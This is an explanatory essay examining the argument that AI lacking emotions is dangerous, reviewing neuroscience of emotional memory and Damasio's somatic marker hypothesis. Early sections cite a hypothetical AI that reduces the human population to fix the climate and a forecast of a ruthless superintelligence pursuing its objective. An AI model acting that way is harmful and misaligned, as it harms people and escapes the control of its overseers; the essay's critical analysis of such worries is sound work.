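# Whether emotions are needed for memory and action control, and what that implies for AI

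## The claim and the terms it depends on

Emotions are responses to things that matter to the one who has them, such as fear at a threat, anger at an insult or grief at a loss. An old tradition sets them against reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), scientists and philosophers of mind tended to neglect emotions for much of the twentieth century, partly because behaviourists, who confined psychology to observable behaviour, distrusted talk of inner states. Interest revived towards the century's end. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that good decisions depend on emotion, drawing on people whose frontal-lobe damage had impaired both their emotions and their decisions. Rosalind Picard's *Affective Computing* (1997) cited him with approval. In the view of the philosopher and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher Aaron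 Sloman, set out in *Damasio's Error* (2009), many AI researchers then wrongly concluded that intelligence requires emotion.

An argument about the safety of AI has grown out of this work. In full it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Emotions determine what human memory keeps.
2. People need emotions to choose actions and to stop them.
3. AI systems have no emotions.
4. A capable agent without emotions behaves like a psychopath (roughly, a callous, manipulative and often impulsive person), or at least lacks the safeguards that emotions give people.
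5. So emotionless AI is dangerous in a particular way: it can pursue a goal with full competence and feel no reluctance about the harm it does in the process.

Guillaume Thierry, a cognitive neuroscientist at Bangor University, makes most of this argument in a few lines of *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea*, an essay published in The Conversation in July 2023. Thierry argues that emotion is crucial for decision-making and that AI entirely lacks it, so people should keep AI as an adviser and never give it executive power. Thierry's example is an AI with the power to resolve the climate crisis. Because humans cause the pollution, the system might begin by reducing the number of humans, and no aversion to causing harm would hold it back.

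Thierry does not mention memory, but others support the premise that memory needs emotion. The book chapter *Machine emotions*, for instance, lists learning, attention, motivation and judgement among the things to which emotions are now thought essential. The premise is linked to danger indirectly, because what people remember of past harm shapes what they do next. A mind that kept the wrong events, or gave all of them equal weight, would have poor guidance when it acted. If memory turned out to work well without emotion, the argument would be weaker, but the claims about choice and restraint would still stand.

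The conclusion could also be true for different reasons. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a future superintelligence to be ruthless because it will search for whatever actions best fulfil its objective. That reasoning doesn't depend on the AI lacking feelings, so refuting the argument from emotion wouldn't refute it.

### The parts of an emotion

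The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates six components of fear using the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear on a path. The hiker judges the bear to be dangerous (the appraisal), heart rate and blood pressure rise (the bodily change), and the hiker has an unpleasant feeling. The upper eyelids rise and the jaw drops (the expression). The hiker also has an urge to flee (the action tendency), but a well-informed hiker may stand still despite the urge. Finally, attention narrows to the bear. The legal scholar Elina Nerantzi (2025) points out in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* that this narrowing is useful because the hiker looks for a place to hide without spending time deciding to ignore the beautiful trees.

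Theorists mostly agree that emotions typically have these characteristics. They disagree about what an emotion is, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, and therefore about which components an emotion could lack. Some identify the emotion with the feeling, some with the evaluation, some with the motivation to act, and some with a mixture. William James proposed in 1884 that the body reacts first and that the emotion is our awareness of the reaction, so that we are afraid because we tremble. The physiologist Walter Cannon objected in 1929 that the visceral reactions in fear and anger are indistinguishable, so we could not identify which emotion we were having by being aware of them. Researchers have still not settled how much bodily reactions differ between emotions.

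Everyday usage is no more settled. Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, observes that some people take it as true by definition that an emotion must be experienced, while others find it obvious that a person can be angry or infatuated without knowing it, even when friends can tell. Long-lasting emotions are particularly hard to define in terms of bodily states, because grief or obsessive ambition can persist for years while those states come and go.

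For the argument about AI, most of these components fall into three groups, and each group supplies a different sense of the word "emotion". (Expression matters mainly to onlookers, and the premises about memory and choice do not depend on it.)

Fear as a *felt state* is the hiker's conscious experience of being afraid. Nerantzi denies that AI has emotions in this sense. On this view, a being must be conscious and sentient (able to feel pleasure and pain) to feel guilt or compassion, and there is not enough evidence that any AI system meets this condition.

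If an emotion is a *bodily response*, fear is a pounding heart and raised blood pressure, together with the brain's monitoring of them. The University of Edinburgh's *Can Computers Have Emotions?* concludes that, on this view, engineers who wanted to give a machine emotions would have to build it to use perceptions of its own bodily reactions as clues about the world. A chatbot has no body to perceive, but a robot that monitored its own motors and battery might come closer to meeting this requirement.

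A *control signal* is any internal signal that changes what a system stores, attends to or does, whether or not anyone feels it. Fear, as a control signal, is whatever in the hiker's brain marks the bear as bad, turns attention towards it, prepares the legs to run and helps fix the event in memory. *Emotions in Artificial Intelligence* (Hermann Borotschnig, 2025), a speculative proposal, uses "emotion" in this sense. The AI would store an affective tag with every event in its memory. When a new situation resembled a past one, the AI would apply the old tag, which could work without being felt.

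The control-signal sense can easily be too broad. A conventional chess program scores positions and plays the move that leads to the best score. That score is a control signal, but hardly anyone would call it an emotion. *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (Sloman, 2004) shows how the claim that emotions are needed for intelligence depends on the definition of "emotion". If the word covers every goal and preference, the claim is a truism, since nothing can select between options without preferring one. If it covers only states in which one process disrupts another, as when we call somebody "emotional", the claim is false, because such states can get in the way of sensible action. Borotschnig's tags fall between these definitions, since they are more specific than preferences in general and need not disrupt anything. Even so, anyone who relies on the control-signal sense has to name the signal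 they mean and show what goes wrong without it.

Some vocabulary applies to all three senses. *Affect* is the general term for states that are good or bad for their bearer and more or less activating. It includes emotions and moods, which last longer than emotions and need not be about anything. *Valence* is how good or bad such a state is, and *arousal* is how activated the body and brain are in it. Terror at the bear has strongly negative valence and high arousal, while feeling a bit down on a rainy afternoon has mildly negative valence and low arousal.

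### Memory and the selection of action

Psychologists usually divide memory into three stages. *Encoding* forms a memory trace during the event, as when the hiker takes in the bear, the bend in the path, and perhaps the smell of the pines. *Consolidation* stabilizes the new memory over the following hours and days so that it lasts. *Retrieval* brings the memory back, as when the hiker tells the story at dinner or hesitates at the same bend a year later.

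Emotion could act at any of these stages, so what memory keeps may not depend on storage alone. If the hiker later recalls the bear but not the trees, fear may have strengthened the storage of the bear, or the hiker may never have looked at the trees and so had nothing about them to store. An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by intervening after the event, when encoding is over.

The word "determine" in the first premise could also mean either that emotion acts as a gate, which controls whether something passes at all, or that it acts as a gain, which makes whatever passes stronger or weaker. Events without emotion would leave no lasting trace in memory if emotion is a gate, and a weaker one if it is a gain.

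*Action selection* is the process by which an animal or machine settles on one of the actions open to it. In the simplest kind, several patterns of activity compete and the strongest wins, as when the hiker jumps back before thinking. In a more complex kind, the system constructs courses of action several steps long and compares them, as when the hiker considers whether to back away slowly or reach for the bear spray. Sloman reserves the word "deliberative" for this second kind and complains that researchers use it for both. We could infer little about whether emotion governs planning from evidence that it governs the jump.

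Selection also includes stopping. The hiker who has begun to run may remember that running can provoke a chase, and stop. Stopping is the part of selection that matters most to the fourth premise, because the safeguard people have in mind is that pity or the prospect of guilt holds back someone who is about to hurt another person.

### What "needed" can mean

The claim that memory or choice needs emotion can mean three things. The strict version is that there is no memory or no choice at all without emotion. A weaker version is that people still remember and choose without it, but do so worse. The third version is that humans need emotion for the job, but a system built differently could do the same job by other means, just as bats use echoes to find their way through a dark wood where people would need light. Emotion could be replaceable in this sense whether the strict or the weaker version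 is true of humans.

Different evidence bears on each claim. A single person who lacked emotion and still made choices would refute the strict version. Testing the weaker version requires comparisons that measure the size of the loss. One working machine would establish replaceability because, as Sloman says of possibility claims in general, a single example proves that a thing can occur. The hard part may be checking that the example is correctly described.

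Brain damage that impairs both emotion and decision-making does not by itself establish any of the three, because two abilities may rely on a common mechanism without either depending on the other. Sloman gives the example of a car with a damaged battery. The damage silences the horn and keeps the car from starting, but this does not show that a car needs a working horn to start.

Sloman suggests that some emotions may be by-products of the mechanisms that manage human thought, much as "thrashing" can be a by-product of running many programs at once on a computer. A thrashing computer spends more time moving data in and out of memory than doing useful work. A fault that restricted it to one program at a time would end the thrashing and also the benefits of running several, even though thrashing contributes nothing to those benefits. The analogy shows only that damage which removes both an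 emotion and an ability does not prove that the ability needed the emotion. Whether human emotions are by-products is an empirical question, and Sloman accepts that many of them have an important biological role.

The claim that no agent can choose without emotion is too strong for the argument about AI. It would make an emotionless machine helpless, whereas the worry is that such a machine would be too effective. Nerantzi, citing Damasio, describes emotions as proven necessary for decision-making, but a few pages later describes AI agents as calculators with intact instrumental rationality, the ability to find effective means to an end. Both statements can be true only if "necessary" means necessary for humans, or if the statements concern different kinds of decisions. Nerantzi's focus on moral emotions such as remorse and compassion suggests the second reading. The argument then requires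 that a machine can replace emotion in working out how to achieve its goals, but cannot, or currently does not, replace it in refusing to do harm.

In casual statements of the argument, the meanings of "emotion" and "needed" tend to shift. For example: "A man whose emotional reactions were dulled by a brain injury made one ruinous decision after another. So decisions need emotion. A chatbot feels nothing. So we cannot trust a chatbot with decisions." In the first sentence, emotion means bodily reactions or signals in the brain, and their loss accompanies worse choices in one man. The second sentence makes emotion a requirement for all decisions. The third is about conscious experience, which nobody measured in the man. To support the conclusion, one would have to identify the signal he lost, show that its loss caused the bad decisions, and establish that the chatbot has neither that signal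 nor anything else that serves the same function.

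## How emotional arousal changes what the brain keeps

Neuroscientists have identified a signal that emotional events set off, and have traced most of its route from the body to the brain regions that store memories of those events. The research began with the familiar observation that people often remember emotional events in more detail. For example, three years after September 11, 2001, people who had been in downtown Manhattan that day remembered it in more detail than those who had been in midtown, several miles away. The neurobiologist James McGaugh, who did much of the founding work in this field, cites the comparison in his chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2014). The comparison alone can't show that emotion made the difference, because the people downtown also saw more, paid closer attention and probably told the story more often. Attention and retelling strengthen memories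 of dull events too.

### From the adrenal glands to the hippocampus

When a hiker meets a bear, the adrenal glands release adrenaline and then, more slowly, cortisol. (Rats release a similar hormone, corticosterone.) Both hormones help the body cope with the emergency and affect how well the brain stores the encounter.

Adrenaline barely crosses from the blood into the brain, so it influences the brain indirectly, by a route that Szeska, Ventura-Bort and colleagues (2025) review in *A vagal route to memory*. The hormone binds to receptors called beta-adrenoceptors on the vagus nerve, which carries information about the internal organs to the brainstem. There, the nucleus of the solitary tract receives the signal and excites the locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline. Noradrenaline is chemically related to adrenaline, and neurons use it as a transmitter. The fibres of the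 locus coeruleus deliver it to regions including the amygdala, the hippocampus and the frontal cortex.

Cortisol enters the brain freely and acts on receptors throughout it, but it seems unable to start the process alone. The chapter *Adrenal Stress Hormones and Enhanced Memory for Emotionally Arousing Experiences* (2007) describes an experiment in which corticosterone raised noradrenaline in the amygdalas of rats that had just learned to avoid a shock, but not in rats that had learned nothing.

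Both hormones affect memory through the basolateral amygdala. A single mild foot shock raises noradrenaline in a rat's amygdala, and the rats with the largest rises remember the shock best a day later. If experimenters destroy the basolateral amygdala or block its beta-adrenoceptors, the stress hormones no longer improve memory.

Memories are stored outside the basolateral amygdala, which sends fibres to the cortex and to the hippocampus, where the elements of an event are bound together. When noradrenaline activates the basolateral amygdala shortly after learning, hippocampal neurons produce more Arc, a protein that helps synapses change their strength. Stimulating the basolateral amygdala also makes it easier to induce long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses, in both the hippocampus and the cortex. In one experiment that McGaugh reports, researchers paired a tone with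 electrical stimulation of a rat's basolateral amygdala. Neurons in the auditory cortex shifted their tuning towards that tone and continued to shift for 45 minutes, although the stimulation was neither rewarding nor punishing.

But more Arc does not guarantee a better memory. In *Possible Role of Dopamine in the Enhancement of Intrahippocampal Arc Protein Expression*, Peshev, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) let rats explore objects in particular places, then infused a drug that activates beta-adrenoceptors into the basolateral amygdala. Arc rose in several parts of the hippocampus. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors prevented much of the rise, so noradrenaline does not act alone. Yet when 26 other rats took a memory test the next day, the treated animals did no better than the controls. The researchers suspect that the rats were too anxious because they had no chance to get used to the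 apparatus first.

### Why the timing of the drug matters

A drug given before a lesson might make the animal more alert, dull the pain of the shock, or change what the animal looks at, but a drug given afterwards cannot affect the lesson in any of these ways. If the animal remembers better a day later, when the drug has worn off, the drug must have acted on consolidation. A useful control is to inject the drug several hours after the lesson, which should do much less because consolidation will be further along.

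The first evidence of this kind came from Carl Duncan, who in 1949 gave rats electroconvulsive shocks immediately after training and found that their memory suffered. McGaugh reasoned that if disrupting the brain after learning could weaken a memory, mild stimulation might strengthen it. Low doses of stimulant drugs strengthened memory in rats and mice when given shortly after training, but not after a delay. Adrenaline followed the same pattern. In a common test, a rat receives a shock on entering a dark compartment, and the experimenter later measures how long it hesitates before going in again. Rats that received adrenaline just after the shock hesitated longer, as though they remembered it better.

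Moderate doses of the stress hormones improve memory, while high doses help less or even impair it, so a graph of memory against dose looks like an upside-down U. The animal's own arousal adds to the effect of the dose. Corticosterone improves rats' memory for the location of a hidden platform in a pool of water, but the same treatment impairs it when colder water makes the task more unpleasant. The hormone also fails to help when arousal is too low. It improved rats' memory for objects when the surroundings were new and mildly stressful, but had no effect in rats that already knew the surroundings well.

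*Mechanisms of emotional arousal and lasting declarative memory* (Cahill and McGaugh, 1998) describes an experiment in which Mark Packard and colleagues used the same timing to find out where the strengthened memory is stored. Rats learned to find a platform in a water maze either by its location, which depends on the hippocampus, or by a visible cue, which depends on the caudate nucleus. Immediately afterwards, the researchers infused amphetamine into one brain region. Infusions into the hippocampus improved only the memory for location, while infusions into the caudate improved only the memory for the cue. Infusions into the amygdala improved both, and the improvement remained when the researchers switched the amygdala off with an anaesthetic before the test, which showed that the amygdala had strengthened memories stored in other regions.

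In people, experimenters can induce arousal after learning without using a drug. In one study that McGaugh cites, participants learned a list of words and then watched a short video, either a comedy or footage of surgery. Both kinds of video improved memory for the words a week later if participants watched within 30 minutes of learning. The videos were unrelated to the words, and the comedy worked as well as the surgery footage, which suggests that this effect depends on arousal rather than on whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. Stimulating the vagus nerve after learning has given less consistent results. A 1999 study of epilepsy patients with implanted stimulators found that a moderate current improved word recognition, but Szeska and colleagues report that some later studies found a benefit and others did not.

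A recent experiment indicates that noradrenaline can alter how a memory ages, as distinct from making it stronger at the start. In *Posttraining noradrenergic stimulation maintains hippocampal engram reactivation and episodic-like specificity* (Gulmez Karaca, Bahtiyar and colleagues, 2025), male mice explored two arenas for ten minutes each. One arena held two identical glass jars, for example, and the other held two light bulbs. Later the mice returned to one arena, which now contained one jar and one bulb. A mouse that remembers which object belongs where will spend longer exploring the one that is out of place.

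Untreated mice still knew which object was out of place after 10 days but not after 14, although they continued to recognize the objects themselves. Mice given 0.3 mg/kg of yohimbine, a drug that raises noradrenaline, immediately after training still knew at 14 days. A dose of 1 mg/kg did not help. At three days the drug gave no advantage, and the treated mice, unlike the controls, did not score reliably above chance. The lower dose helped at three days only when the researchers halved the training time, so that the controls remembered little.

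The mice carried a genetic modification that permanently marked neurons active around the time of training. In the untreated mice, fewer of the marked neurons in the hippocampus became active again at the 14-day test than at the three-day test, while more of the marked neurons in a frontal region did. The treated mice kept using the hippocampus. This fits an older idea that memories usually lose detail as they come to depend less on the hippocampus, and it suggests that arousal can delay the change. Earlier work in rats had found similar preservation when noradrenaline acted specifically on the basolateral amygdala.

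### Propranolol and amygdala damage

If noradrenaline strengthens emotional memories in people, blocking its receptors should remove the memory advantage of emotional events without changing memory for neutral ones. Larry Cahill, McGaugh and two colleagues tested this prediction in 1994. They gave healthy young adults either a placebo or 40 mg of propranolol, a beta-blocker that enters the brain, and showed them slides illustrating a story. Some participants heard an emotionally arousing story and others a closely matched but more neutral one. A week later, those who had taken propranolol remembered less of the arousing story than those who had taken the placebo. Memory for the neutral story did not differ between the two groups.

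Because the participants took propranolol before the story, it could have affected their memory by dulling their emotional reactions or by making them sleepy or inattentive. The researchers also checked for these effects and found that they did not explain the result. Still, the experiment does not separate the drug's effect on memory storage from its other effects as cleanly as the animal work does, and it is persuasive mainly because its result agrees with that work.

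The 1994 result has not always replicated. In *Memory for emotional material*, O'Carroll, Drysdale and colleagues, including Cahill, showed the same slides to 36 healthy young adults. One group received 40 mg of propranolol, another 40 mg of nadolol (a beta-blocker that stays out of the brain), and the third a placebo. Both drugs lowered blood pressure as expected. A week later, all three groups remembered the emotional part of the story better than the rest, and neither drug made any difference. With 36 people divided among three groups, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the 1994 result cannot be as dependable as its frequent citation suggests. *The role of propranolol in reducing emotional memory consolidation and reconsolidation*, a systematic review by Olivera Figueroa, Lonergan and Brunet of trials published up to 2011, also describes the findings in this area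 as inconsistent.

Brain damage can also remove the signal. A few people have lost the amygdala on both sides of the brain but kept the surrounding tissue. In 1997 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues tested two of them and found impaired long-term memory for emotionally arousing material. Cahill and McGaugh reviewed this and similar studies and report that such patients remember relatively unemotional material normally. The patients also appeared to react normally to the emotional material when they saw it. One woman told the investigators, unprompted, how strongly she disliked a particularly unpleasant item, but she later recalled it no better than the neutral ones.

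The woman appraised the item as horrible and said she felt its horror, but the feeling did not improve her memory, as such feelings usually do. Cahill and McGaugh suggest that the human amygdala may be less important for having an emotional reaction than for turning the reaction into better recall. They add that other studies implicate the amygdala in emotional responses to unpleasant things, and damage to it affects behaviour in ways that go beyond memory.

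Studies point to different sides of the amygdala as important for emotional memory. *Verbal and Nonverbal Emotional Memory Following Unilateral Amygdala Damage* compared seven people with left-sided damage and seven with right-sided damage to 18 people with other brain damage and 36 healthy people. Participants saw emotional and neutral pictures with accompanying stories and tried to recall them 24 hours later. People with left-sided damage lost the usual advantage for emotional material, while those with right-sided damage kept it but remembered less overall. In an early brain-imaging study, however, activity in the right amygdala while people watched distressing films correlated at 0.93 with how much they recalled three weeks later. There was no such correlation for neutral films. Because a correlation doesn't establish that the activity caused the better recall, the patient results are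 stronger evidence that the amygdala matters, though the role of each side remains unsettled.

### Stimulating the amygdala directly

Wahlstrom, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding the signal, rather than blocking it or destroying its source. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects*, they supplied the signal when there was no emotion to produce it. Their eight participants had epilepsy that drugs could not control, and surgeons had placed electrodes deep in their brains to locate the source of the seizures. Some took part more than once, with new pictures and a different stimulation site each time, for a total of 14 sessions.

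In each session, the patient looked at 80 neutral objects and 80 outdoor scenes for three seconds each. For a random half of the pictures, the researchers passed a weak current (0.5 to 1 milliamp) through the basolateral amygdala for one second, starting when the picture disappeared. The current came in short bursts, a pattern that had improved memory in earlier studies of rats and people. About 22 hours later, with no stimulation, the patient saw all 160 pictures again, mixed with 160 new ones, and judged each as old or new.

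The researchers measured memory with *d*′ (d-prime), which corrects for a person's tendency to answer "old" when guessing:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of old pictures that the person calls old, and the false-alarm rate is the share of new pictures that the person calls old. The function *z* converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A *d*′ of zero means that the person can't tell old from new. Stimulation raised *d*′ for objects by an average of 0.23 and changed it for scenes by −0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If someone calls 60% of old objects and 20% of new objects old, a gain of 0.23 would raise the 60% to about 69%, assuming the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

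No patient reported an emotional response to the stimulation during the learning phase. After the memory test, the researchers checked whether patients could feel the current by giving each of them 10 real and 10 sham stimulations in random order and asking each time, "Did you feel anything?" As a group, the patients could not reliably tell the real ones from the shams. The patient who did best noticed three of the ten real stimulations and reported feeling one sham.

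The gain for objects was highly significant (*p* < 0.0001). The claim in the paper's full title, that stimulation helps memory for objects *but not scenes*, has weaker support. Finding an effect for objects and none for scenes is not enough to show that the two effects differ. That requires a test of the interaction between stimulation and picture type, and the standard version of that test was not significant (*p* = 0.21). Wahlstrom and colleagues did find a difference when they calculated the gain separately for each session and compared objects with scenes (*p* = 0.0023). They argue that this analysis addresses the question more directly, and that their sample was too small to fit the fuller model they would have preferred. Both analyses are reasonable, but they disagree and the study had only eight patients, so it is better to leave the question open. The patients also remembered unstimulated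 scenes less well than unstimulated objects, so their memories of the scenes may have been too weak to strengthen.

Some anatomical evidence suggests that the difference is real. In five of the patients, single pulses to the amygdala evoked larger responses in the front of the hippocampus, which is more involved in memory for objects, than in the back, which is more involved in memory for places. The study is also limited because all the participants had epilepsy, and in five sessions the amygdala was among the suspected sources of the seizures. The researchers compared each patient only with himself or herself, which removes differences between patients but doesn't show that the results hold for people without epilepsy.

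The object result is still informative, because the current bypassed almost everything that normally comes before the amygdala's signal. There was no threat, and the patients had no reason to look harder at some pictures than others, since they could not know which ones the current would follow. Hormones in the blood are also an unlikely explanation, because patients remembered the objects followed by the current better than others they had seen only about seven seconds earlier or later, and a hormone would have lingered and helped both.

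So a signal that strengthens memory need not be felt. The patients may have had a faint feeling that they failed to report, and a detection test this small can't exclude that for every person. But a feeling that people miss when asked about it directly is not what anyone means by fear or grief. The woman with amygdala damage had a strong feeling that didn't improve her memory, while stimulation improved the patients' memory without, as far as anyone could tell, causing any feeling. Of the three senses of "emotion", this evidence ties only the control signal to memory. The body's response usually starts that signal, but an electrode can start it instead.

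### Gate or gain

For most human memory, the amygdala's signal changes how strongly something is stored but isn't needed to store it. People without a working amygdala still remember neutral stories, pictures and lists of words. In the 1950s, William Scoville and Brenda Milner examined ten patients who had undergone surgery on the inner part of the temporal lobe, often including the amygdala, and concluded that removing the amygdala on both sides did not appear to impair memory. Rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala can still learn to avoid a shock, although stress hormones no longer improve the memory.

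*Adrenal Stress Hormones and Enhanced Memory for Emotionally Arousing Experiences* describes activation of the basolateral amygdala as a "general gateway" for the effects of hormones and transmitters on memory. Those effects require the amygdala, but memories can form without it.

Two findings complicate this conclusion. First, in *A Specific Role for the Human Amygdala in Olfactory Memory*, 20 people with one-sided amygdala damage had trouble matching odours to their names an hour after smelling them, and one person with damage on both sides was severely impaired even at recognizing the odours. All of them learned lists of words normally. For smells, then, the amygdala may do more than strengthen memories that form elsewhere. Second, a drug that lowers cortisol below its normal resting level impairs memory for neutral as well as emotional material. Ordinary memory may therefore need some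 cortisol, although a resting hormone level is not really an emotion.

A gain can eventually act like a gate, because memories fade and a small boost can determine which of them remain, as it did for the mice on the lower dose of yohimbine. On this reading, the most favourable one, the claim that emotions determine what memory keeps is partly right. But McGaugh lists several other influences, including attention, repetition, practice at retrieving a memory, and how well an experience fits with what a person already knows. He also describes people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can recall ordinary days in as much detail as most people recall weddings and accidents.

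The first premise of the argument about AI therefore needs rewording. Emotional arousal strengthens some human memories and helps them last, through a signal that works whether or not anyone feels it. A lack of feelings would not by itself prevent a machine from giving important events more weight.

### What the extra strength costs

Bisby and Burgess (2017) argue in *Differential effects of negative emotion on memory for items and associations* that negative emotion can strengthen memory for an item while weakening memory for what appeared with it. They review experiments in which participants studied pictures of objects or people against various backgrounds. Participants recognized negative items better than neutral ones but were worse at identifying the background on which each negative item had appeared. In another experiment, participants studied events made up of a person, a place and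 an object. If one element was negative, such as an injured person, the parts of the event were less closely linked in memory, so recalling one part was a weaker predictor of recalling the others.

Bisby and Burgess accept that people stare at the injured person and ignore everything else, but doubt that this fully explains the effect. In one experiment, the items were neutral and the background signaled a possible mild electric shock. Participants recognized the items as well as they did against safe backgrounds, but were worse at remembering which item went with which background. Brain imaging suggests that this is because negative items reduce activity in the hippocampus, which predicts memory for the links between items. Activity in the amygdala predicts later memory for the items themselves.

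This seems to conflict with the result in mice, which remembered the link between object and place for longer when noradrenaline was high. But the mice learned about jars and light bulbs in calm conditions and received the drug afterwards, whereas the people formed their memories while something unpleasant was in front of them or about to happen. These differences could explain the conflict. Memory for detail can also suffer in another way. Adolphs, Tranel and Buchanan (2005) found evidence that the amygdala directs resources to the gist of an emotional event, which may help explain why eyewitnesses can be right about what happened but wrong about the details.

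Timing can even reverse the effect. In *Post-retrieval noradrenergic activation impairs subsequent memory depending on cortico-hippocampal reactivation*, Heinbockel, Leicht and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when arousal follows the recall of an existing memory. Participants learned word-picture pairs on the first day. On the second day, 21 people took yohimbine, 21 took hydrocortisone (the drug form of cortisol), and 20 took a placebo. They then tried to recall half of the pictures from their words. The researchers timed the pills to take effect only after this recall. On the third day, participants took a final test on all the pairs.

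The groups did not differ overall, and yohimbine's effect appeared only when the researchers looked at how strongly each memory had come back on the second day. In the placebo group, pairs that participants had recalled quickly and with strong activity in the left hippocampus were especially likely to be remembered on the third day. In the yohimbine group, the same signs predicted a lower chance of being remembered. Hydrocortisone had no such effect. The result needs replication because it rests on an interaction within groups of about 20, and earlier studies of drugs given after retrieval have found effects in opposite directions. If the result holds up, a rise in noradrenaline does not always protect what a person has just recalled. Yohimbine also raised participants' blood pressure without changing their mood ratings, so here too the signal affected memory without a reported change in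 feeling.

The most serious harm is the intrusive memory, an image of a past event that returns involuntarily and is a core symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Bisby and Burgess propose that it arises when the amygdala strengthens the memory of the worst part of the event, such as an attacker's knife, while the hippocampus fails to tie that memory firmly to a time and place. On this account, anything that resembles the knife can bring the image back without the context that would mark it as past. An experiment in which some volunteers drank a small amount of alcohol before watching film of traumatic events supports the part about context. The alcohol impaired the kind of spatial memory that depends on the hippocampus, and those who drank it had more intrusive memories over the following week.

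Noradrenaline may contribute to the other half of the imbalance. McGaugh cites studies in which people who took propranolol within hours of a trauma showed fewer physiological signs of PTSD a month later. Wounded military personnel who received morphine, which inhibits noradrenaline release, also had fewer signs of PTSD months afterwards, although they may have differed from those who didn't receive it in other ways that affected their risk. These findings are relevant to the idea that emotional memory makes people safer by reminding them of past harm. Remembering the bend where a bear appeared is useful to a hiker, but a memory so strong that the hiker sees the bear again at every rustle of leaves makes it harder to judge where the danger is.

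## The somatic marker hypothesis and its tests

The second premise of the argument about AI, that people need emotions to choose, became well known mainly because of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). Some of them could remember, talk and reason as well as ever, yet repeatedly made ruinous decisions. Damasio proposed that they did so because they had lost bodily signals that mark some options as bad. Researchers have tested this idea since the 1990s, mostly with a card game.

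The vmPFC is a region without agreed borders. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, use the term for the lower half of the inner surface of the frontal lobes and the adjoining part of the surface above the eye sockets. Two patients with "vmPFC damage" may therefore have lost somewhat different tissue.

### EVR and Elliot

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Damasio described a patient, EVR, who had been prudent and responsible until he was 35, when surgery to remove a brain tumour damaged his vmPFC on both sides. Schneider and Koenigs recount that he then lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganized, and went bankrupt in an ill-advised business venture. His marriage ended, a new relationship with a disreputable partner soon failed, and he eventually moved in with his parents. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that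 even choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more.

Nine years later, in *Descartes' Error*, Damasio described a patient he called Elliot. A tumour the size of a small orange had pressed on Elliot's frontal lobes from below, and surgeons had removed it along with the tissue it had damaged. Scans showed damage to the vmPFC on both sides, but it was worse on the right, where Elliot had also lost the white matter in the core of the lobe. The rest of his brain, including the regions for movement and language, was intact. Elliot, too, lost his job, went bankrupt with a disreputable business partner and divorced twice.

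Elliot and EVR are very probably the same man, so treating them as two independent cases would probably count one patient twice. Their histories match closely, and Eslinger helped study both. Damasio doesn't mention EVR in his chapter on Elliot, but he explains in the book's notes that he gave patients pseudonyms and left out identifying details.

Elliot's difficulty was hard to find in the laboratory. His intelligence was in the superior range. He had no trouble with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning, though most patients with frontal damage keep using the old rule. He also did well on social problems, such as how to keep a spouse from getting angry about a broken flower pot. He thought of as many good solutions as healthy people did, and paid more attention to consequences. After listing plenty of workable options in one session,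 he added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

At work, Elliot understood a client's documents but might spend a whole afternoon deliberating whether to sort them by date, size or relevance. Damasio concluded that Elliot's decision-making failed late, at or near the moment of choice. That may be true of Elliot, but not of everyone with similar damage. Schneider and Koenigs review studies in which vmPFC patients found fewer feasible solutions than healthy people when searching for an apartment, and fewer valid ways to deal with social problems such as an angry friend at a party.

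Damasio noticed only later that Elliot described his own ruin without any sign of distress. After looking at photographs of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said that topics that once stirred strong emotion in him no longer caused any reaction. Damasio's group later studied twelve patients with this type of damage, and all twelve made poor decisions and had flat emotions.

Later studies have been less consistent. In one cited by Schneider and Koenigs, vmPFC patients reported normal feelings when experimenters induced different moods, and more negative emotion than usual in their lives overall. In another, patients felt little regret when a gamble they had turned down did better than the one they had chosen. A third found normal regret, and the patients who lacked regret may have had damage that extended further to the side. It is therefore uncertain how much emotion vmPFC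 damage removes. This is a separate question from whether the loss explains their bad decisions.

### How a somatic marker works

Suppose a business owner could win a valuable client but would lose a friend by doing so. To decide by calculation alone, the owner would have to estimate every gain and loss over the coming years, measure money and friendship on a common scale, and keep all the intermediate results in mind. Damasio argues that human attention and working memory could not do this in a reasonable time. He thinks patients like Elliot come closer to deciding this way than healthy people do.

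In Damasio's theory, when a bad outcome of some option comes to mind, the person has an unpleasant gut feeling before any calculation. Damasio calls this feeling a *somatic marker*, from the Greek *soma*, body. It directs attention to the danger and may lead the person to drop the option at once, leaving fewer options to compare. Positive markers encourage the person to choose an option. For example, the thought of a rescued business can make a year of reduced pay bearable.

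People learn most of their markers. When someone chooses an option that turns out badly, their body reacts, and the brain stores the connection between the option, the outcome and the bodily state. When the person next considers that option, this connection re-creates part of the bodily state.

It can do so by two routes. In the *body loop*, the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala change the body, for example by speeding up the heart or increasing sweat. The somatosensory cortex, which maps the state of the body, then registers the change. In the *as-if body loop*, the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala bypass the body and make the somatosensory cortex adopt roughly the pattern of activity it would show if the body had changed. Damasio suspects that children rely mainly on the first route and that adults use the second more as familiar situations recur.

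Damasio uses "emotion" for changes in the body and brain, and "feeling" for the perception of those changes. He allows that a marker on either route can steer a choice unconsciously, without any feeling. The hypothesis thus covers all three senses of "emotion": a gut feeling is a felt state, a marker in the body loop is a bodily response, and an unconscious marker in the as-if loop acts only as a control signal. Anyone who cites Damasio to show that decisions need feelings relies on only one part of the theory.

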